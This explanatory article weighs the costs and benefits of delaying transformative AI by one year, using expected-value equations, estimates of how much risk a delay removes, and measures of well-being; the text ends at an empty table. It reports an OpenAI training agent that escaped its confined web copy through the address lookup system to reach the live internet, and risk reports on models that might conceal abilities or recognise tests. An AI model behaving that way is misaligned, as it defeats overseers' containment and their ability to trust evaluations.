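# The value of delaying transformative AI by one year, measured in human well-being under different ethical views

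## The question and the basic calculation

The value of delaying transformative AI by one year is the good or harm that would result if the technology arrived a year later than it otherwise would. About 170,000 people die each day, a figure that the philosopher Bostrom (2026) sets against the dangers of AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Sufficiently advanced AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them, so during a delay people might die whom it could have saved. The same AI might also kill everyone, and an extra year of preparation might make that less likely. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large these effects are, whose lives one counts, and how one counts them.

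Critics of fast AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether and when to have. The operation may kill the patient at once. Waiting may give the patient access to a more skilful surgeon, but the disease may kill the patient first. A calculation for AI therefore needs to estimate the harm from waiting as well as the danger of going ahead.

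### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser found that most people who heard the definition imagined a much smaller change. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. The term includes what other writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly the range of human abilities, and superintelligence, which goes well beyond them.

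An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition limited to extinction would leave out a nuclear war that permanently reduced the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that advanced technology made permanent. A permanent dictatorship might leave most people now alive with decades to live, so a calculation of deaths needs the probability of extinction, which is lower than the probability of existential catastrophe as a whole. Bostrom considers only extinction, and adds that even a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

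The calculation depends mainly on two probabilities. Transition risk is the probability that the arrival of transformative AI causes an existential catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, while the world waits. The world faces the transition risk once, whenever the transition comes, but faces the background risk every year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) similarly distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger AI model, from "state hazard", the danger of living with existing models. A pause in development stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because a model in use can do harm at any time. Part of the background risk therefore comes from AI itself.

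Nobody knows which outcome will follow, so the calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this as a weighted average. For example, a 1% chance of losing 800 lives is an expected loss of eight lives. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person must treat that gamble like the certain loss of eight lives, but nearly all models of AI timing start from expected value.

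The discount rate is the percentage by which a calculation reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, sets it at 3.5% for the first 30 years, so a benefit 20 years away counts for about half. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* divides this rate into three parts. Half a percentage point is for pure time preference, or impatience. One point allows for catastrophic risk, and the remaining two reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, when extra money will benefit them less. The rate for health benefits is only 1.5%, on the argument that this last reason does not apply to them.

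Impatience is the only one of these parts that is purely a matter of values, and the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a plausible range for it of 0 to 1% a year. The allowance for catastrophes needs care in a calculation about AI, because it can count the same danger twice. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, notes that a discount rate can be read as the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI, so a calculation that already has a separate term for background risk should leave that risk out of its discount rate.

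### The equation

A year of delay removes some transition risk. The value of that is the fall in risk multiplied by whatever a catastrophe would destroy. Against it stand the benefits that people receive a year late or, if they die in the meantime, never. The extra year also brings its own background risk, and that too one must multiply by what a catastrophe would destroy. Last come side effects, which can have either sign. Bostrom lists many bad ones, among them a shift of AI work to less scrupulous developers, but he grants that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money to safety research. In symbols:

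D = rV − B − hV + S

D is the value of the delay. The fall in transition risk is r, the value that a catastrophe would destroy is V, the cost of postponing the benefits is B, the background risk is h, and S stands for the side effects, positive if they are good on balance. Setting D to zero and solving for r gives the break-even risk reduction, the fall in transition risk at which one year of delay does exactly as much good as harm:

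r* = h + (B − S) / V

Delay is worth having if the year can be expected to remove more risk than r*, and harmful if it removes less.

An imaginary world has 8 billion people, of whom 60 million die each year. These figures are close to the real ones. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths in 2025 and a population of about 8.2 billion. If the transition goes well, everyone who is alive to see it lives until 100 years from today. A catastrophe kills everyone and so destroys 800 billion life-years (a life-year is one year of one person's life). The 60 million people who die during a year of waiting lose 100 years each, or 6 billion life-years. Background risk of 0.1% a year adds an expected loss of 0.8 billion life-years. Ignoring illness, poverty and side effects, the break-even risk reduction is 6.8 divided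 by 800, or 0.85 percentage points.

Suppose that transition risk starts at 10%. If a year of safety work lowers it to 9%, the delay saves an expected 8 billion life-years and loses 6.8 billion, a net gain of 1.2 billion. If the year lowers the risk only to 9.5%, the delay saves 4 billion life-years and does more harm than good. The rate of safety progress is the fraction by which transition risk falls in one year of waiting. When the risk starts at 10%, this rate must exceed 8.5% a year for the delay to do more good than harm. If the risk started below 0.8%, even a year that eliminated it would lose more life-years than it saved.

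The short equation is somewhat too hard on delay. It charges the full price for postponed benefits, although some of them would never have come, because the transition might have failed. A fuller version compares two expected values. With p for the initial transition risk, going ahead now is worth (1 − p)V, which is 720 billion life-years in the example. Waiting is worth

(1 − h)(1 − p + r)(V − B)

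plus the extra year that everyone lives if a catastrophe is coming anyway. With these corrections the break-even point in the example drops from 0.85 to about 0.7 percentage points. The gap between the two versions widens as transition risk rises, so at high risks the short equation is only a guide to which quantities matter.

### Facts and values

Some terms in the equation are forecasts that better evidence could in principle settle, while others also depend on what a person thinks matters.

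| Term | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in transition risk (r) | How much danger does a year of waiting remove? | None |
| What a catastrophe destroys (V) | How many people would otherwise live, how long and how well? | Do people who do not yet exist count? Do distant years count for less? |
| Postponed benefits (B) | Who dies, falls ill or stays poor during the year, and could AI have helped them? | Does a loss weigh more when it falls on the worst off? |
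| Background risk (h) | How likely is a catastrophe from other causes? | None |
| Side effects (S) | What else would the delay bring about? | How does a loss of freedom, say, compare with a loss of life? |

If side effects are set aside, the threshold r* depends only on the ratio of B to V. Someone who values every year of life twice as much as other people do will double both quantities and get the same threshold. A moral view changes the threshold when it increases one quantity but not the other.

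Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, accept every forecast in the example, and both expect a year of waiting to cut transition risk by half a percentage point. Anna counts only people who are alive today. Her break-even figure is 0.85 percentage points, so she concludes that the delay would do harm. Ben also counts everyone who might live in later centuries, and he estimates that a catastrophe would destroy 80,000 billion life-years, a hundred times Anna's estimate. In his calculation the year of waiting still loses 6 billion life-years, because he thinks people in later centuries would lose little if the transition came a year later. His break-even figure is about 0.11 percentage points, so he concludes that the delay would do a great deal of good. Further research on AI safety could change how much they both expect a year to reduce the risk, but it would not settle which of the two thresholds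 to use.

But Ben's threshold cannot fall below the background risk of 0.1 points, no matter how much value he places on the future, unless the delay has good side effects. This is because a catastrophe from another cause would destroy the same future that he wants to protect from AI. People who care most about later generations therefore have a strong reason to estimate background risk correctly, even though it makes little difference to Anna.

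Facts and values cannot always be separated this clearly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, the best choice in his model is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for vastly higher incomes. If well-being levels off as people grow rich, the best choice is to accept only a 4% chance, with the same growth and yearly risk. Researchers can partly measure how quickly well-being levels off by studying how people live and what risks they take for money. But anyone making the calculation for all of humanity also has to decide whether those private choices are the right guide.

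The equation ranks options by their outcomes, so it cannot account for some moral objections. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose others to a risk of death without their consent may reject the gamble even if its expected value is favourable. Others may similarly doubt whether governments are entitled to hold back a cure.

### Where the question came from

The modern form of the question goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which discusses what is lost by delaying advanced technology and the settlement of space. Bostrom argued that someone who wants the greatest total well-being over all time should put safety far ahead of speed, while someone concerned with existing people has to weigh the two. Bostrom later observed that most of the work that followed focused on humanity's long-term future.

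Economists came to the problem from the study of growth. Jones argued in 2016 that as a society becomes richer, it may be better off slowing its growth or redirecting innovation towards saving lives. His 2023 paper applied similar reasoning to AI. It favoured caution, but found that much larger risks can become acceptable if AI also brings medical advances that lower mortality, because people would then be risking years of life to gain years of life.

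Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only this trade-off between lives. It counts only people who already exist, and under most of its assumptions it favours short delays or none. Bostrom had planned to cover the interests of future generations too, but he explains in a note at the top of the online forum version that he set that part aside because of length. He adds that an overall judgment about the best date would have to include other important factors.

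As of December 2026, no AI system has changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, but AI models help with the research that produces their successors, and that research tends to speed up as the models improve. Proposals to slow it have become specific. According to Gan, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that slower progress could give safety work another year or two, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run per month, for example at 1%. Gan points out that the extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to reduce the danger, and that nobody has yet measured how much a month of that research reduces it.

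## What a one-year delay is and how it changes the risk

A law that stops AI work for twelve months will probably not postpone transformative AI by twelve months. Whatever delay it does cause may reduce the danger a lot, a little, or not at all. Before applying any ethical view, we therefore need to estimate how long the real delay would be and how much transition risk would fall during it.

### Net delay

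Net delay is how much later transformative AI arrives than it would have without a given action, after accounting for how others react to that action. Nobody can observe when the technology would have arrived without the action, so forecasters can only estimate the net delay, even afterwards. Measures that nobody calls a pause can also cause a net delay. Bostrom's examples are taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

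Suppose companies in one country would build transformative AI 36 months from now, and their closest foreign rivals are four months behind. The leading country's government bans the work for twelve months. Its own companies would then finish in month 48, but the foreign companies would still finish in month 40, so the net delay is four months. If researchers and investors move abroad during the ban and speed the rivals up by a month, the net delay falls to three months. If the rivals had been copying much of their work from the leaders, they might instead lose three months because they have nothing new to copy, and the net delay would be seven months.

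When such a twelve-month ban produces only four months of net delay, people wait four months longer for better medicine, and safety researchers gain four months. But the leading country still gives up its whole lead, and its companies and workers still bear the cost of a full year's ban. The twelve-month ban is therefore worse than a short one that produces the same net delay.

It also matters whether the delay is to the capability, so that nobody can build the system until later, or only to deployment, so that a developer has the system but holds it back. Anthropic delayed deployment in 2026, according to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which appears in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. This delayed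 public access by about four months without delaying the capability. In the meantime, Anthropic offered the models to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

Holding back a model's release leaves some of the danger in place. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe when the company uses them internally than when customers use them. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself can also use it to build the next one.

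AI companies could also delay transformative AI by slowing down instead of stopping. On 12 September 2026 Amodei urged them to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Working at half speed for two years postpones the result by one year, as a one-year stop would, but researchers keep receiving new models and have twice as long to study each one.

The size of a slowdown also depends on the baseline it is measured against. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company improving at that rate could cut its pace by a quarter and still improve its models about 50% faster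 than it did the year before.

### When safety improves fastest

A one-year delay may reduce risk much more at some times than at others. Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone has a system they could deploy as full AGI. Phase 2 is any further time people choose to wait before deploying it at scale.

During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know which algorithms the final system will use. In Phase 2, they can examine the system itself, watch how it behaves in a confined setting, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall". In his account, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months (Phase 2a) and still fast for about another year (2b). Once researchers have solved the easier problems, progress falls back to roughly its Phase 1 speed for several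 years (2c) and finally becomes very slow (2d).

In symbols, if the transition risk starts at p₀, and developers spend t₁ years in a stage where the rate of safety progress is g₁, t₂ years in a stage where it is g₂, and so on, the risk at launch is

p = p₀ × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

If the risk starts at 20%, a year of Phase 1 at a rate of 10% lowers it to 18%, a fall of two percentage points. If the first year of Phase 2 consists of three months at an annual rate of 80% and nine months at 40%, it lowers the risk from 20% to about 9%, a fall of 11 points. These rates are illustrative, but they show how two delays of the same length could differ fivefold in how much they reduce the risk. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

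His argument for the windfall rests on general considerations, not data. Others have reached similar conclusions about early delays. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is a post by a co-author of Plan A, a proposal for an international deal to slow AI development. The co-author imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of their safety work once it appeared. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from an earlier round of the debate, makes the related objection that a pause at that time would have left researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on.

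The first practical obstacle to collecting the windfall is noticing that Phase 2 has begun. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If a company and its reviewers can disagree about an early warning threshold, they may also disagree about when to stop. Developers must also keep the system confined while they study it, and they may not have a year to do this if a competitor is close behind.

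Waiting can also help people learn how dangerous the system is. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk fails 19 tests in 20. A single pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly. This works better than any fixed delay if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

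### Who stops

Bostrom compares three ways a pause might come about. In one, the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. No government has to set up an enforcement system, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so there is little danger that it becomes permanent. The length of the lead also limits the net delay. Bostrom considers it unclear who is ahead now and estimates any lead at a few months.

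A company that stops AI development for longer than its lead over rivals may lose the means to make AI safer. The discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a story in which Anthropic stops on its own, includes the objection that the company could no longer afford the computing power its safety research needs. Its rivals might not spend more on safety or adopt the precautions it recommends.

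A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also go wrong in more ways. Its rules might create paperwork without reducing the danger, or a national security exemption might move the work into the military. Bostrom thinks a ban that grows out of a broad political movement against AI is more likely to last too long than one that officials adopt for practical reasons. A government could instead permit deployment once a system meets certain safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

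The imaginary national moratorium was so ineffective because rivals were free to continue. An international agreement could prevent that if it covered every country and inspectors could verify compliance. But then development could not resume anywhere if the agreement lasted longer than it was needed. Bostrom notes that the people in charge might find reasons each year to wait one more year. He also fears that strict enforcement could lead towards a worldwide totalitarian system. A more modest agreement might have the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

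Agreements can also collapse. One contributor to Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. Another, who wrote *Five counterintuitive insights*, estimates a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's members or comes close enough to force them to act. A third estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. These are rough judgments about a deal that does not exist, but they imply that a signed ten-year agreement has an expected net delay of well under ten years. *We're not ready*, an older post, favors having the whole world pause at once but is less certain that a partial pause would do good.

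OpenAI's pause of September 2026 shows how hard it is to quantify a real case. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. On 20 September it found that it could reach the live internet through the system that looks up web addresses, and it used this route to send 19 questions to an outside chatbot. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company gives 1 October as the end of the pause.

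The stop lasted less than two weeks, but the net delay could be longer or shorter. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run, which may have set it back by more than the pause itself. Its researchers may also have kept planning experiments and analysing old ones during the pause, which would shorten the delay. If another company was going to build transformative AI first, the net delay for the world was zero, however much time OpenAI lost. The gain in safety is easier to identify, because OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers. The episode gives Bostrom's argument some support, since a capable agent exposed a gap that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case did not exist. It also shows that the confined setting in which he expects rapid progress can fail to contain an agent.

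### Estimates of how much risk a year removes

The available estimates of how much a one-year delay would reduce transition risk are personal judgments, mostly from people who work on AI risk and see some value in slowing down.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an early attempt, starts with a guess that superintelligence arriving in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This lies between 90%, a possible figure for a world with no safety work, and 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for this century assuming humanity makes a serious effort. If solving the problem takes about 50 years at a steady pace, each year removes one percentage point of risk. The paper also gets one point a year by guessing the yearly rate directly, but the two methods are hardly independent.

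More recent estimates compare whole strategies. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) describes five situations with progressively less political will. The best, Plan A, has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. In the worst, Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety, and he puts the risk at 75%.

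In *Five counterintuitive insights*, the co-author estimates a 20% chance of "a great future" with no slowdown. The estimate rises to 50% with a ten-year slowdown that simply caps computing power, with no exception for safety research, and to 95% with a ten-year slowdown that follows the proposal closely.

Dividing these changes by the number of years gives a rough average:

| Estimate | Chance of the bad outcome | Average fall per year | Equivalent rate of safety progress |
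|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 50% to near zero over 50 years | 1 point | 2% in the first year |
| *Five counterintuitive insights*, simple slowdown | 80% to 50% over 10 years | 3 points | about 5% |
| Greenblatt, Plan E compared with Plan A | 75% to 7% over 10 years | 6.8 points | about 21% |
| *Five counterintuitive insights*, well-run slowdown | 80% to 5% over 10 years | 7.5 points | about 24% |

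The larger figures probably overstate what time alone achieves. Greenblatt's Plan A differs from Plan E in money, cooperation and political will as well as in years, so ten years of waiting without the rest would reduce the risk by less than 68 points. The Plan A co-author makes the same distinction, and thinks the gap between a well-run slowdown and a simple one is larger than the gap between a simple one and none. In this view, the reduction in risk depends on how much useful safety work people do, partly with the help of AI, and on whether developers can give up efficient but dangerous methods. A well-run five-year slowdown could therefore remove more risk than a badly run ten-year one.

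The estimates also cover different outcomes, and none is for extinction alone. A future can fall short of great without any catastrophe, so the numbers used to calculate deaths should be smaller than these.

The averages also hide differences between years. If risk fell from 75% to 7% over ten years, by the same proportion each year, the first year would remove 16 points and the tenth fewer than two. The starting level matters just as much. A person who thinks the transition risk is 5% cannot expect a year to remove more than five points, and if a year cuts the risk by 5% of its level, it would remove only a quarter of a point. Expert surveys help estimate the level of risk, but not how much another year of preparation would change it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites two older surveys, one with an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe and the other with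 a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

Even the risk from existing models is poorly known. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment throughout its models is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. But it says it could be wrong, because the models might conceal abilities, recognise tests more often than the company believes, or change suddenly as developers make them larger.

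In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

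If the risk is low mainly because today's systems have limited abilities, it is a poor guide to the danger from much more capable ones. If specialists with unusual access cannot confidently tell a low present risk from a higher one, nobody can yet detect a fall of one or two points in a future risk. The estimates in the table may still be the best available, but they are still untested.

### Whether delay could add risk

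People have given several arguments that waiting would make the transition more dangerous. The best known concerns hardware. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of an earlier debate about pausing, explains that a ban on training larger models might slow research on algorithms slightly but would not stop chips from improving. When the ban ended, companies would rush to use the better chips, and AI would advance in one jump instead of gradually. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix faults in simpler systems first.

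The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power and algorithms improve. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these give a 13.5-fold yearly gain, of which computing power contributes about 58% on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a twelve-month ban stopped all progress in algorithms, but companies kept building data centres and used all their computing power on the first day after the ban. They would recover about seven of the twelve months at once, leaving a net delay of about five months that ended with a sudden 4.5-fold increase in computing power.

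Governments could avoid this by also limiting the growth of data centres, or by making companies scale up in steps when the pause ends. The Plan A co-author wants more chips during a slowdown, because they would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, a deal could ban AI reasoning that humans cannot read, and developers could make up for the lost performance with extra computing power. But the co-author also calls these chips "dry tinder" that could feed a faster race if the deal broke down. Plan A would therefore place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side would struggle to defend its machines and would destroy them rather than let the other seize them. Such elaborate precautions suggest that the danger is real for long agreements, but a single year gives much less time for hardware to pile up.

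A second worry is that competition will undo any benefit of a delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to show that even a very large shared danger may not slow a race. Suppose that two companies each value winning at 50 and would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and that whoever deploys first has a 10% chance of causing one. Deploying first is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −55, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. Each company therefore races, although both would prefer that neither did. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, the two values would be −955 and −1,000, and the advantage of going first would still be 45, because each company's expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever one deploys first.

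This cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If one company's restraint led to a delay in which safety work cut the risk to 5%, waiting would be worth −50 even if the rival then won the whole prize, which is better than −55. In this case, a larger catastrophe would strengthen the reason to wait. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players who choose before the race begins can settle on mutual restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. For a race already in progress, he suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share the gains. His argument is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country, but a much weaker objection to a mutual pause.

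A one-sided pause could raise transition risk if it passes the lead to less careful developers. In the earlier example of a national moratorium, suppose the leading companies would have had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the foreign ones a 14% chance. Four months of extra safety work would probably not make up the difference. The added risk would be a reason to oppose the ban even for someone who placed no value on getting the benefits of AI sooner. This objection would not apply if the rivals were equally careful, or if the ban were shorter than the lead.

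Bostrom also warns that a moratorium with an exemption for national security could militarise AI by shifting work from companies to armed forces. He expects this to mean more attention to destructive uses, less openness and democratic oversight, and perhaps less competent safety work. It might also make it easier for a small group to seize power using AI. He grants that an international agreement could avoid some of this if it covered all new frontier systems and had effective inspections. Fast development also carries a risk of a power seizure. The Plan A co-author expects the industry to approach a monopoly by default, and thinks that openness rules during a slowdown would let more companies compete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that human decisions and institutions cannot speed up along with technology, so a very fast transition would leave little time to stop anyone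 from misusing it. The effect of a pause on the risk of a power seizure therefore depends mainly on whether military projects have to stop too.

The last argument is that delay prolongs exposure to AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent. Such systems could help people make biological weapons, control swarms of drones or destabilise politics, and a more advanced AI might have provided defences. Bostrom adds that because new medicines need long trials, he expects any sharp change in death rates around the time AGI becomes possible to be a rise. The calculation should include this danger as background risk. Subtracting it from the fall in transition risk as well would count it twice.

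One reply is that the older dangers are small by comparison. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, or 0.001 percentage points a year. That is a thousandth of the one-percentage-point yearly gain the same paper expects from safety work. But the comparison leaves out engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which the paper considers the largest source of danger apart from AI. Another reply is that delaying deployment gives defenders time. Amodei says many companies secured their systems during the months when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. He is defending his own company's record, but a delay could plausibly help against threats that defenders can prepare for.

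### Low, middle and high values

The range is simplest to state as a rate of safety progress, because the change in percentage points depends strongly on the starting risk.

| Value | What the year of net delay is like | Rate of safety progress | Risk removed if it starts at 10% | Risk removed if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An early or one-sided stop passes the lead to less careful developers | −5% | −0.5 points | −2.5 points |
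| Middle | Most developers slow down and ordinary safety work continues | 5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| High | Developers and governments use the year well, close to deployment | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

The middle value matches the Plan A co-author's estimate for a simple slowdown and is somewhat above the estimate from 2022. The high value is close to the two estimates for well-run international efforts, so reaching it would take much more than the passage of time. No comparable estimate exists for a harmful delay. The low value, which is negative, would result if a year of safety work cut the risk by a twentieth while the change of leading developer raised it by a tenth. Someone who thinks a mutual pause with inspections is achievable has reason to favor the upper half of the range, and someone who expects only national bans has reason to take the low value seriously.

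## Ways to measure human well-being

A fall in transition risk is a change in probability, so comparing it with the deaths and illness from a year's delay requires a common unit for what a catastrophe would destroy (V) and what people lose by waiting (B). Life-years are the simplest unit, but they count a year in agony the same as a year in good health. Correcting for this requires a view of what makes a life go well.

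### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else, as money is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being in the usual way, into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, the harms of a year's delay would include the pain that better medicine would have relieved, the grief of bereaved families, and the pleasure that people who died would otherwise have had. If the delay made people less afraid of AI, that relief would count as a benefit.

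In Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, only the intensity and duration of a pleasure matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates a difficulty with this view by describing a choice between 80 years as a human and a life of any length as an oyster that feels faint pleasure. If Bentham is right, a long enough oyster life must be better. Many people would refuse it at any length, and John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Robert Nozick raised another objection by imagining a machine that gives a person any experience they like for the rest of their life. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Advanced AI might make such a machine possible, and whether delaying it would be a loss depends on whether Nozick was right.

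According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists favoured this approach because they can observe choices more easily than feelings. On this view, a delay can affect well-being in more ways, since people want things they will never experience, such as long lives for their grandchildren. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's timing paper mostly counts the pleasant years people would have and ignores their other preferences, including any concern for future generations. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

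He cites no survey, and people's first answers may not show what they would want on reflection. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what a cook's or a gardener's life is like. Some theorists therefore consider what a person would want if they knew all the facts. But nobody yet knows what it is like to live for 1,000 years, so this approach does not show how much risk people should accept.

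Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. A year's delay would deprive people of discoveries and years with their friends. If the list includes autonomy, another year in which humans make the important decisions could be a benefit. Critics find it elitist to say that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers therefore count an item only when the person also wants or enjoys it.

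All three theories count most early deaths and painful illnesses as losses. They differ much more on how good a future would be if AI kept people content but left them little to do or decide.

### Four practical units

To count life-years, researchers use mortality tables to estimate how long people of a given age would otherwise live, and add up the years.

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, British health officials measure QALYs using patients' ratings of their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula that reflects the general public's views turns these ratings into a score, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative scores are worse than being dead. In POST's example, a patient would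 live three years at 0.61 without treatment, or five years at 0.97 with it, so the treatment adds 3.02 QALYs (4.85 instead of 1.83). The ratings don't cover loneliness or boredom, so a healthy person who is lonely or bored can still score 1.

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Researchers estimate how much something like unemployment changes people's answers to surveys about how satisfied they are with their lives. The British government values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices (HM Treasury, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, 2021). When a member of parliament asked in June 2026 about plans to update the guidance, the Chancellor referred to the existing document (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

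HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) explains the range. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the paper assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as death. One QALY therefore equals seven WELLBYs. Dividing the official value of a QALY, about £70,000, by seven gives the low figure of £10,000. The high figure comes from a survey experiment in which 282 people made choices that revealed how much they would pay for greater life satisfaction.

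The value of a statistical life is the amount of money people trade for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists estimate these values from surveys or real choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

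HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* warns that the equivalent British figure measures the value of small changes in risk, not the value of a life. This matters for AI because a transition risk of 10% is not small. Someone who would accept $142 to run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death might well refuse $1.42 million to run a 1 in 10 risk.

### One death in four units

Suppose a 60-year-old woman dies of heart disease a year before AI produces a cure. She would have lived another 20 years with the cure, at a health score of 0.8 and a life satisfaction of 7. Suppose a life satisfaction of 2 is as bad as being dead. The table compares her death with that of a 20-year-old who would have lived another 60 years at the same levels. It also includes a 60-year-old who survives until the cure but spends that year at a health score of 0.5 and a life satisfaction of 5. The figures are illustrative and leave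 out discounting and the grief of others.

| Loss from the delay | Life-years | QALYs | WELLBYs | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
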